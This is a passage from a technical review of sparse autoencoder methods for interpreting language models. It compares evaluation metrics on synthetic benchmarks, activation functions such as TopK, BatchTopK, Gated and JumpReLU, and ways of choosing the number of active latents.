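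The same thing happens on SynthSAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin builds a reference dictionary from the first 4,096 true features and gives it their exact activations. It scores 1 on both MCC and latent F1, although it omits three quarters of the features. The table compares this dictionary with a hypothetical one that also has 4,096 latents but merges all 16,384 features in equal groups of four. The values are approximate calculations that treat the directions as random.

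| Score | 4,096 features recovered exactly | All features merged in fours |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, averaged over matched pairs | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same total divided by all true features | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| MMCS over all true features | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Share of all true features above 0.8 | 25% | 0% |
| Uniqueness | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MMCS ranks the merged dictionary higher, even though none of its latents isolates a feature. Each merged latent has a similarity of 0.5 with all four of its features, whereas the exact dictionary scores 1 on a quarter of the features and about 0.13 on the rest. MMCS is therefore a poor guide for choosing between narrow dictionaries. MCC ranks the two correctly but does not show how many features are missing, so papers that report it should always state the number of latents and the number of true features. Korznikov and colleagues give MMCS for SynthSAEBench, while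 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give MCC, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Chance-level scores also differ between datasets. On SynthSAEBench, 4,096 random latents would get an MCC of about 0.15, because each has 16,384 features it could resemble by chance. In the 100-dimensional data that Korznikov and colleagues use, 3,200 random latents would get an MMCS of about 0.35, because chance similarities are larger in fewer dimensions. Scoring an untrained dictionary of the same size gives a useful baseline.

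### What synthetic data leaves out

SynthSAEBench represents every feature as a single direction and adds the features' contributions together. It has no equivalent of the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. Its directions also don't reflect the feature hierarchy, so "golden retriever" would be no closer to "dog" than to any other feature, whereas related concepts in a language model may well have related directions. The generator draws each input independently, although neighbouring tokens in a text often share a subject.

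The features in this test data have no meaning and no effect on any later computation. Chanin notes that researchers therefore cannot run two common tests of language-model autoencoders, which check whether people find a latent interpretable and whether changing it alters the model's answers. Models trained on board games are a partial alternative, because researchers know the state of the board.

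Nobody knows the right settings for synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they cannot determine how many features a language model has, how strongly these are correlated or how deep their hierarchy is. Real activations may also have properties that nobody has thought to include. The settings can change the conclusions, so a finding from one synthetic dataset needs checking on several others. When Chanin varied the benchmark's firing rates and the spread of its strengths, the rank correlation between MCC and one popular score for language-model autoencoders ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

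Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer that SynthSAEBench is a lower-bound test, with data constructed so that the linear representation hypothesis is true. They argue that a design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a language model, but that a successful design still needs to be tested on one. They add that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language-model autoencoders, including designs that reconstruct their inputs well despite having poor latents.

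This argument holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other respects. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that their features are independent, so more realistic data could only be harder. But their data has much more interference than SynthSAEBench. If all features have equal strength and random directions, reading one feature with a dot product gives a typical error of about 44% of its strength in their data, compared with 21% in SynthSAEBench. An autoencoder could fail with 20 active features in 100 dimensions and still work in a larger space, even one with correlated features. A failure is therefore most informative when it persists as the researcher reduces the overlap between features.

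## Choosing the activation function and sparsity penalty

The activation function and the sparsity penalty together control which latents fire on an input and how strongly. Interference between features makes this hard, because a latent's pre-activation (its value before the activation function is applied) is often slightly positive even when the matching feature is absent. Suppose the pre-activation is 2 when the feature is present with strength 2, and 0.3 when only other features are present. A ReLU keeps both values, so the latent fires falsely when the feature is absent. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.4 stops the false firing but also reduces the correct activation to 1.6. In the plain autoencoder, the same bias affects both the detection of a feature and the estimate of its strength, while most newer designs separate the two.

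### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The L1 penalty makes activations too low even without interference. Consider a single feature of strength x, and a latent that points in exactly the right direction and has activation a. The loss is

(x − a)² + λa

Its derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero when

a = x − λ/2

So the activation with the lowest loss is always below the true strength, an effect called shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.1, as in the two-dimensional example in the first section.

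The shortfall is the same at every strength, so it matters most for weak features. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.2 loses half its activation, and one weaker than 0.1 has an activation of zero. The shortfall also depends on the overlap between feature directions. If two active features have a dot product of −0.6, as features 1 and 3 did in the earlier example, the activations that minimize the loss are each 0.25 too low.

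Researchers can measure shrinkage without knowing the true features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, held the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then adjusted the activations to minimise reconstruction error. Activations tended to rise in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, but not in those trained without one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. The L1 autoencoder's activations rose by 22.5% on average, while those of an autoencoder without the penalty fell by 0.05%. The adjustment still cut the second autoencoder's squared error by 65%, so its individual activations were inaccurate but not consistently too low.

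*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two faults in L1 training, shrinkage and dead latents. A latent is dead when its pre-activation is negative on every input. The ReLU then outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so the latent cannot recover through the reconstruction error.

The L1 penalty also takes little compute and gives every active latent a gradient. But its coefficient does not set L0 directly, so reaching a particular L0 takes several training runs or an automatic controller.

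### Moving the penalty from L1 towards L0

Shrinkage would disappear if the penalty depended only on how many latents were active. Gradient descent cannot minimise that count directly, because a small change in a positive activation leaves it unchanged. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, approach the count gradually with a method called p-annealing. Their penalty is

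λ(f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … + fₘᵖ)

At p = 1, this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches zero, every positive activation contributes close to 1, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. At p = 0.2, an activation of 1 contributes 1 and an activation of 4 contributes only 1.32, so increasing the activation of an already active latent adds little to the penalty.

A low p makes the penalty non-convex, which makes training more likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum if p is low from the start. Karvonen and colleagues saw this in early experiments, so they keep p at 1 for the first part of training and then lower it steadily to 0.2.

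The coefficient λ has to change along with p, because the same activations give a different total penalty under each exponent. After each change in p, the method computes the penalty on recent batches with the old and new exponents and rescales λ to keep the total the same. If all active latents have equal strength, the remaining shortfall is p times the original. In the example with λ = 0.2, it falls from 0.1 to 0.02 when p is 0.2.

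The method penalizes weak activations more steeply than an L1 penalty does. At an activation of 0.01 and p = 0.2, its penalty is about eight times as steep as L1 with the same coefficient. This helps remove false firings caused by interference, but it can also remove weak instances of a true feature.

Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on language models trained on chess and Othello games, where they could compare latents with known properties of the board. Autoencoders trained with p-annealing detected these properties better than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, and about as well as the Gated autoencoders described next, which need more computation. Since p-annealing changes only the penalty, it can be combined with other architectures.

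### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the L1 penalty but apply it only to the part of the encoder that detects features. For latent j, the encoder first computes a gate value

gⱼ = wⱼ · (x − b) + aⱼ

where x is again the activation vector. The latent's activation is then

fⱼ = ReLU(sⱼ wⱼ · (x − b) + aⱼ′) if gⱼ > 0, and 0 otherwise

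The gate and the strength estimate share the encoder weights wⱼ, but the strength estimate has its own scale sⱼ and bias aⱼ′. In the example at the start of this section, a gate bias of −0.4 blocks the false reading of 0.3. With a scale of 1 and a strength bias of 0, the true feature keeps its full activation of 2.

The training loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + … + ReLU(gₘ)) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

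The first term in the loss is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, which are used in place of the on-off decision because a step function gives no useful gradient. With only this penalty, the gate biases would fall until every gate closed. The third term prevents this by requiring the positive gate values to reconstruct the input as well. The L1 penalty shrinks the gate values without shrinking the activations used in the final reconstruction.

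The reconstruction x̂_gate uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values cannot influence the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the third term train the decoder too, results got worse. The extra reconstruction requires running the decoder twice, which adds about 50% to the computation in each training step. Total training time usually grows by much less, because much of it is spent generating or loading the language model's activations.

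In tests on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders typically needed about half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for similar reconstruction quality. The same paper reports a test of how much of this gain came from removing shrinkage. The test kept a trained L1 autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions fixed and learned a new scale and bias for each latent's activation. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated autoencoder. The L1 penalty had therefore led to worse directions as well as lower activations, so rescaling an existing L1 autoencoder helps much less than training a Gated one.

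### TopK

The TopK activation function removes the penalty altogether. It keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W(x − b))

The rows of W are the encoder vectors wⱼ. The training loss is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with an extra term to prevent dead latents. The loss doesn't penalize the strength of the latents, so it doesn't systematically shrink them. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. Gao and colleagues adapted the method from earlier work on image data and found that it reconstructed activations of GPT-2 small better than ReLU autoencoders with the same L0. They also used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

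The main drawback is that every input gets the same number of latents. If k is 32 and an input contains 10 true features, up to 22 other latents fire. If another input contains 50, at least 18 features have no latent of their own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed count is probably not ideal and that constraining only the average count would be better.

A TopK autoencoder also becomes specialised to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k slightly after training, reconstruction improved, but larger increases made it much worse. Multi-TopK adds a second reconstruction error to the training loss, computed with four times as many latents and weighted by one eighth. This largely solved the problem but slightly worsened reconstruction at the original k. Multi-TopK is useful for varying the number of active latents without retraining.

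An autoencoder can use a different activation function after training than the one it was trained with. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and then keeping only its largest activations was sometimes better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. Because this requires no retraining, it is easy to try on an existing L1 autoencoder that has too many weak firings.

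Jacquier and Vakalopoulou (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add a penalty back to TopK, applied before the selection. One version is an L1 penalty on only the unselected latents, so it does not directly reduce the selected activations. The other penalises the sum of the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 2 for four equal activations and 1 for a single one, and it stays the same if all of them double, so it favours concentrated activity without favouring small activations. Their tests on vision models suggest that such penalties can make TopK latents more interpretable, but interpretability is weaker evidence than recovery of known features.

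### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the average number of active latents instead of the number on each input. For a batch of n inputs, the function keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two inputs with these pre-activations:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
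| Input A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Input B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

TopK keeps the two largest numbers on each input, which are 3.0 and 2.5 on A, and 1.5 and 0.3 on B. BatchTopK keeps the four largest numbers in the table, which are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 on A, and 1.5 on B. If the numbers below 1 are interference, TopK wrongly drops the 2.0 on A and keeps the 0.3 on B, while BatchTopK keeps only the true features on both inputs.

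However, the latents that fire on B now depend on the other inputs in the batch. If all four pre-activations of the other input were above 1.5, no latent would fire on B. A finished autoencoder should always give the same result for the same input, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch selection with a fixed threshold after training. This threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each batch. A latent then fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds the threshold.

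In the example, the smallest activation kept is 1.5. If another batch gave 1.1, the threshold would be their average, 1.3. Cut-offs would vary widely between such small batches, but they should vary little with the 4,096 inputs per batch that Bussmann and colleagues used, so the fixed threshold should closely reproduce the behaviour in training. However, a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee an average of k active latents, and the average may differ from k on text unlike the training data.

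On GPT-2 small, a BatchTopK autoencoder used from one to more than 80 latents per input. The lowest counts came from the start-of-text token, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were more interpretable.

TopK can recover far more features than BatchTopK. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, when all features fired with the same strength, TopK recovered nearly all of them and BatchTopK recovered almost none.

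### JumpReLU

BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, which can be a problem if features differ in strength. Suppose one latent detects a feature of strength 1 and has little interference, while another detects a feature of strength 5 and often has interference of 1.5. A shared threshold below 1 lets the second latent fire falsely, and a threshold above 1 stops the first from firing. Separate thresholds of 0.5 and 2 would work for both.

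JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θⱼ for each latent. If zⱼ is the pre-activation,

fⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

A Gated autoencoder with shared encoder weights computes the same function, with a threshold of aⱼ′ − sⱼaⱼ. The two differ in how they are trained. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replace the three-term Gated loss with

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

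The best threshold is easy to calculate for a single feature whose latent points in the right direction. Keeping an activation of strength a adds λ to the loss, and removing it adds a² to the squared error, so the latent should fire only when a is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.25, the best threshold is 0.5. The latent misses instances of the feature weaker than this but does not shrink stronger ones, so an instance of strength 2 keeps its full activation.

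Learning this threshold by gradient descent is difficult. Suppose a latent's threshold is 0.5 and its pre-activation on some input is 2. Raising the threshold to 0.51 changes neither the activation nor the penalty, so the gradient is zero. The same is true for every input whose pre-activation is not exactly at the threshold. The average loss over all possible inputs changes smoothly, though, because raising the threshold switches the latent off on a small share of them.

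*Jumping Ahead* estimates this average effect with a straight-through estimator, which uses the real step function to compute the activations but substitutes an approximate derivative when computing gradients. The approximation is zero unless the pre-activation lies within a narrow window of width ε around the threshold. For the count of active latents, it is

−1/ε if zⱼ is within ε/2 of θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

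The activation's derivative is the same expression multiplied by θⱼ, because an activation at the threshold drops from θⱼ to zero when the latent switches off.

For example, if the window is 0.1 wide and 20 of the 1,000 inputs in a batch have pre-activations inside it, the average derivative of the count is −20/(1,000 × 0.1), or −0.2. Raising the threshold by 0.01 should then switch the latent off on about 2 inputs in 1,000. Training tends to raise the threshold when the resulting drop in the penalty is larger than the estimated increase in reconstruction error.

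The width of the window is an extra setting. The gradient is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide, because the estimate includes inputs far from the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* used a width of 0.001 on normalised data. Its penalty trains only the thresholds, so only the reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder weights.

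In tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0, and better than Gated autoencoders. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but replacing the original activations with JumpReLU's reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions less at two of the three sparsity levels.

JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did. An L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so it discourages strong activations on so many inputs, but JumpReLU's penalty is the same for strong and weak activations. *Jumping Ahead* reports that these frequent latents tend to be less interpretable, although they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. An Anthropic update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes very frequent latents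 as a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage, and says they are harmful mainly when L0 is high. It is therefore worth checking how often latents fire after switching from L1 to one of these methods.

### Anthropic's version of JumpReLU

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the different way in which Anthropic trains JumpReLU autoencoders. The sparsity penalty is

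λ(tanh(4f₁‖v₁‖) + … + tanh(4fₘ‖vₘ‖))

Here ‖vⱼ‖ is the length of the decoder direction. Including it in the penalty means the length doesn't have to be fixed at 1. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If the decoder direction has length 1, an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.38, 0.5 contributes 0.96, and 2 contributes almost exactly 1. The penalty therefore approximates a count of active latents, with almost no pressure to shrink strong ones.

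Unlike a count, this penalty has a gradient with respect to the activations, so it trains the encoder weights as well as the thresholds. The window around the threshold is also much wider, with a width of 2 on data scaled so that the average length of an activation vector is the square root of its dimension. The thresholds start at about 1.1, so at first any pre-activation between about 0.1 and 2.1 helps adjust them. The coefficient λ rises steadily from zero throughout training, and a small additional penalty on latents that do not fire helps prevent dead ones.

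Conerly and colleagues say they have not extensively tested the individual choices, so it is unclear which of them matter. Some independent evidence supports the method as a whole. The 2025 LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original method needed about 2 billion tokens of training. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and changing the penalty coefficient seemed to have no effect. The post also reports never getting the original method to work on toy data with known features. Anthropic's version worked on that data without a very long training run, and L0 responded to the coefficient as it does in an L1 autoencoder.

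JumpReLU's separate thresholds do not always clearly help. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well. The benchmark's features have similar average strengths, which may limit the advantage of separate thresholds. BatchTopK is therefore reasonable for researchers who want to set the average number of active latents directly, and JumpReLU is worth the extra tuning mainly when features are likely to need different thresholds.

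### What a penalty on strength can add

Methods that avoid shrinkage also lose a constraint on how strongly latents fire. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents evidence that this constraint can matter. It trained autoencoders from different random starting points and measured what share of the 50 most important latents appeared in more than one run. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, the share was 95–100% in every language model tested.

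TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU gave less consistent results in models where a single direction accounted for at least 93% of the activations' variance. The 50 most important latents were shared 7 to 53 percentage points less often than the dictionary as a whole. In the two Gemma models tested, the most important latents were at least as consistent as the rest under every method, so the problem depends on the language model.

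The same paper then added a penalty on activation strength to a Gated autoencoder trained on GPT-2. The share of the top 50 latents found across runs rose from 11% to 98%. The unexplained share of the variance fell slightly, from 0.157 to 0.146, while L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. The gain in agreement across runs came from constraining the strengths. With a weaker penalty, agreement was 89% when the penalty's gradient updated only the strength parameters, but 10% when it updated only the shared encoder weights.

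One possible explanation is that several latents with partly opposing directions can reconstruct a large activation in many ways. For example, two latents in exactly opposite directions give the same result with activations of 12 and 2 as with 10 and 0. An L1 penalty would be 14 for the first pair and 10 for the second, but TopK has no penalty that favors the second pair if both latents are among the k selected.

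When one direction dominates the activations, it is worth training a second autoencoder from a different starting point. If the most important latents differ between the two, a small penalty on their strengths is worth trying, though it brings back some shrinkage.

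## Choosing how many latents may be active

Whichever activation function researchers choose, they have to set L0, either directly through k or indirectly through a penalty coefficient. Papers on new designs usually report results at several values of L0 and treat the choice as a trade-off, because activating more latents improves reconstruction but makes them harder to study. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues instead that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too low or too high gives the latents wrong directions.

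### How a low limit tilts latents

Allowing too few active latents can distort the dictionary. For example, suppose features 0 and 1 have directions at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they appear. Feature 1 appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 0 on 10%. The autoencoder has a latent for each feature, but only one latent may be active per input. If both latents point in the right directions, the autoencoder reconstructs inputs with a single feature exactly. When both features appear, it reconstructs one and misses the other, which leaves a squared error of 1, so the expected squared error over all inputs is 0.10.

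Now tilt feature 1's latent by an angle θ towards feature 0. The squared error on inputs with feature 1 alone rises from 0 to sin²θ. On inputs with both features, it falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ, because the tilted latent captures part of each. The expected error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The expected error is lowest, at about 0.07, when tan 2θ = 2/3, which is a tilt of about 17 degrees. Inputs with feature 0 alone don't affect this result, because that feature's latent still reconstructs them perfectly. Training on reconstruction error therefore favours the wrong direction.

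Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for any number of orthogonal features, assuming a TopK autoencoder with no biases and the same weights for its encoder and decoder. If some inputs have more than k active features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. For small angles, tilting a latent towards a missing feature removes error in proportion to the angle and adds error in proportion to the angle's square, so a small enough tilt always reduces the expected error.

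The theorem's condition applies to each input, so even if TopK's k equals the true L0, inputs with more active features than average still exceed the limit. BatchTopK can give those inputs extra latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK as well, but they did not test this. Their theorem suggests that TopK may need a k above the true L0.

### Experiments with a known L0

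Their smallest experiment has five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the true dictionary but moved away from it during training, and its latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0. A bad starting point therefore cannot explain the failure.

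When the correlations were −0.4, the four latents gained a negative component of feature 0 instead. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together. With no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

The theorem does not predict this last result or the negative components. It requires only that features sometimes appear together, and it always predicts a tilt towards the missing feature. The results probably differ because the trained autoencoders have biases. A bias can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so tilting a latent helps only if the latent's activity predicts whether that feature is more or less common than usual. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the theorem to which features will mix in practice.

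A larger experiment has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 50 latents at three settings:

| L0 in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are worst |
| 11 | The latents match the true features |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

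A high L0 causes damage for a different reason. When more latents are active than necessary, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, and training does not favor the true one. The LessWrong post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. An L0 of 6 slightly damaged some latents, but an L0 of 8 completely broke most of them. An L0 of 8 is about 1.6 times the true value, the same ratio as 18 to 11, so the excess an autoencoder can tolerate depends on the data.

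A low L0 early in training can produce wrong latents that remain after L0 is raised. In the 50-feature experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 gradually from either 20 or 2 to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then kept it there for another 5,000. The autoencoder that started at 20 recovered the true features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. A researcher who changes L0 during training should therefore start above the target and lower it, as happens when a sparsity penalty rises gradually from zero.

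The 20-feature experiment also included training on two reconstruction errors at once, one with 4 active latents and one with 8. When the two errors had equal weight, the latents still mixed features. When the error for 8 latents had 20 times the weight, the autoencoder recovered all the true features, although neither 4 nor 8 was correct on its own. The right weight could be identified only because the true features were known, and the post offers no way to choose it for a language model.

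### Why the usual plots favour wrong dictionaries

Researchers commonly compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the 50-feature experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied this test to an autoencoder with the correct encoder and decoder directions, allowing it only five active latents on average. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the autoencoder trained at the same L0.

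The trained autoencoder had a bias and the true dictionary did not, but a rough calculation suggests that this explains less than a third of the gap. The true dictionary reconstructed worse at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1, according to the companion post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the trained latents bore almost no relation to the true features but still reconstructed better. A training method that recovered the features perfectly would therefore look worse at low L0 on a plot of reconstruction against L0.

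Much of the evidence for newer activation functions comes from comparing reconstruction at equal L0. The possibility that this L0 was too low weakens that evidence, because part of the functions' advantage may then have come from mixing correlated features more effectively. Reconstruction error can still help find failed training runs, but it cannot rank dictionaries by recovery unless L0 is known to be high enough.

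### Finding the right L0 from the decoder

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more similar. In the example above, suppose a second latent also tilts 17 degrees towards feature 0. The cosine similarity between the two tilted latents rises from 0 to about 0.08, and each has a similarity of 0.29 with feature 0's own latent. The proposed measure, called c_dec, averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

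c_dec = (sum of |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)| over all pairs i < j) / (m(m − 1)/2)

As before, m is the number of latents and vᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap, c_dec was still lowest close to the true L0.

They also prove that c_dec rises when several latents mix in the same extra feature, provided that the true features are orthogonal. But a low c_dec does not show that the latents match the true features, because any set of orthogonal directions has a c_dec of zero, even one rotated away from every true feature. In superposition, even the true dictionary has a c_dec above zero. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.03, so a c_dec value is informative only when compared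 with those of other autoencoders of the same width on the same layer.

A dictionary with fewer latents than features needs a lower L0. With 25 latents for the 50 features, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once. The latents were also cleanest near this L0, although having too few latents still caused some mixing.

A practical search could go as follows:

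1. Fix the layer, the training data and the width.
2. Train BatchTopK autoencoders at widely spaced values of k, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800.
3. Measure the L0 of each finished autoencoder, since it can differ from k. In tests on an image model by Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, a BatchTopK autoencoder with a k of 140 had an L0 of 153.
4. Plot c_dec against L0 and read the curve from right to left. Choose a value just above the point where c_dec begins to rise steeply.
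5. Train a few more autoencoders around that value from different starting weights, and compare them on a task with labelled data if one is available.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the 50-feature data with Anthropic's method, a wide range of penalty coefficients gave an L0 close to 11. If L0 hardly changes over a range of coefficients, its value there may therefore be the right one.

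They also tried to avoid the sweep by adjusting L0 during training. The procedure starts with a high L0, estimates every 100 steps how c_dec responds to changes in L0, and adjusts L0 accordingly. It worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because there c_dec is nearly flat just above the right L0 and reacts slowly to changes, which makes it easy to overshoot.

### Results on language models

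Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2b and one layer of Llama-3.2-1b. They compared c_dec with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a classifier that uses only a few latents can detect labelled concepts.

On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it fell steeply as L0 rose, then stayed almost level over a wide range that included its minimum. In both models, the steep part ended at an L0 of about 200, where probing scores peaked. On layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

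JumpReLU also performed much better than BatchTopK on the probing tasks when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a high L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others at the same time. At an L0 of 750, most BatchTopK directions had very small dot products with typical inputs, which suggests little mixing, but unusually many had very large ones. JumpReLU may reduce this problem because it has a separate threshold for each latent.

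Most of the open autoencoders they found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which covers a few layers of two small models. Many open autoencoders differ in width, and by their own argument a narrower dictionary should have a lower L0. The results are a good reason to test L0 values above 100, but they don't support 200 as a general recommendation.

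They acknowledge that c_dec is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum, and that it matches probing scores less well at high L0. They recommend using it with other tests where possible. c_dec is most valuable for models of subjects such as biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to test. Probing scores are only indirect evidence of recovery, so their agreement with c_dec does not prove that 200 is the true value.

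### Missed features and false alarms

The 50-feature data has no interference, so the right L0 gives both correct directions and correct firing patterns. With interference, there may be no single L0 that gives both. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, the latents missed fewer appearances of their features (higher recall) but fired more often when the features were absent (lower precision).

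Suppose a latent can read as high as 0.5 from interference when its feature is absent, and the feature sometimes appears with a strength of only 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 catches the weak appearances but lets in some interference, while a threshold of 0.6 removes the interference but misses the weak appearances. Allowing more active latents generally lowers the threshold, so changing L0 reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

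The best balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on the purpose. A researcher searching for every sign of a dangerous behaviour may accept false alarms, while one who wants to describe a latent from a few examples needs precision. Lowering L0 in training is a risky way to gain precision, because it can also turn the latents' directions away from the true features. Raising the thresholds after training reduces false alarms without changing the dictionary.

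SynthSAEBench also shows why the number of active features in the data is not always the right target. The data's true L0 is 34, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 25 as a good setting for most designs with 4,096 latents, because a dictionary of that size can cover only about that many active features.

### Steering a penalty towards a target

For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty coefficient of an L1 or JumpReLU autoencoder during training to reach a chosen L0. After each batch, it updates a running average of L0 and compares it with the target. If the average is too high, the controller multiplies the coefficient by 1 + Δ, and if it is too low, by 1 − Δ, where

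Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |average L0 − target| / target)

The tanh function limits the size of each step. The factor g is normally 1, but it drops to 0.01 when L0 is moving towards the target, which helps prevent overshooting. For example, if the target is 25 and the average is 30, Δ is about 0.00029. If the average stayed at 30, the coefficient would double in about 2,400 steps. Once L0 begins to fall, the adjustments become 100 times smaller.

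Another option is to put the target into the training loss. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which fine-tunes new autoencoders from existing ones, uses the penalty

(L0 / target − 1)²

This penalises an L0 above or below the target. Training uses a smooth approximation of the number of active latents. The finished autoencoders had at most 1% more active latents than the autoencoders they started from.

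Both methods make it easier to compare SAEs at equal L0, but neither shows whether the target L0 is right. With JumpReLU, the L0 that training settles at under fixed coefficients can be a clue. A controller removes this clue because it keeps changing the coefficient until L0 moves away from that value. It is better to look for the value with fixed coefficients first and use the controller afterwards.

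### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed reconstruction error. Describing one input requires naming each active latent and stating its strength. With m latents and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m) bits

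The shortest description of a model's activations lies between very dense and very sparse codes. A published autoencoder for GPT-2 small has an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 latents. If each active latent's strength takes 7 bits, the code takes about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending all 768 original activations at the same precision. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but identifying the active latent would take about 1,999 bits and its strength another 7, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by 7 instead of adding it.) This comparison ignores the published autoencoder's reconstruction error.

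To apply the method, a researcher sets a maximum error and trains autoencoders of different widths and L0 values that all meet it. The researcher then rounds each autoencoder's activations as coarsely as the error limit allows, calculates how many bits they need, and keeps the autoencoder that needs the fewest in total. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that this method selected an autoencoder whose latents resembled pen strokes. Autoencoders with more active latents represented small fragments, while those with fewer represented nearly whole digits.

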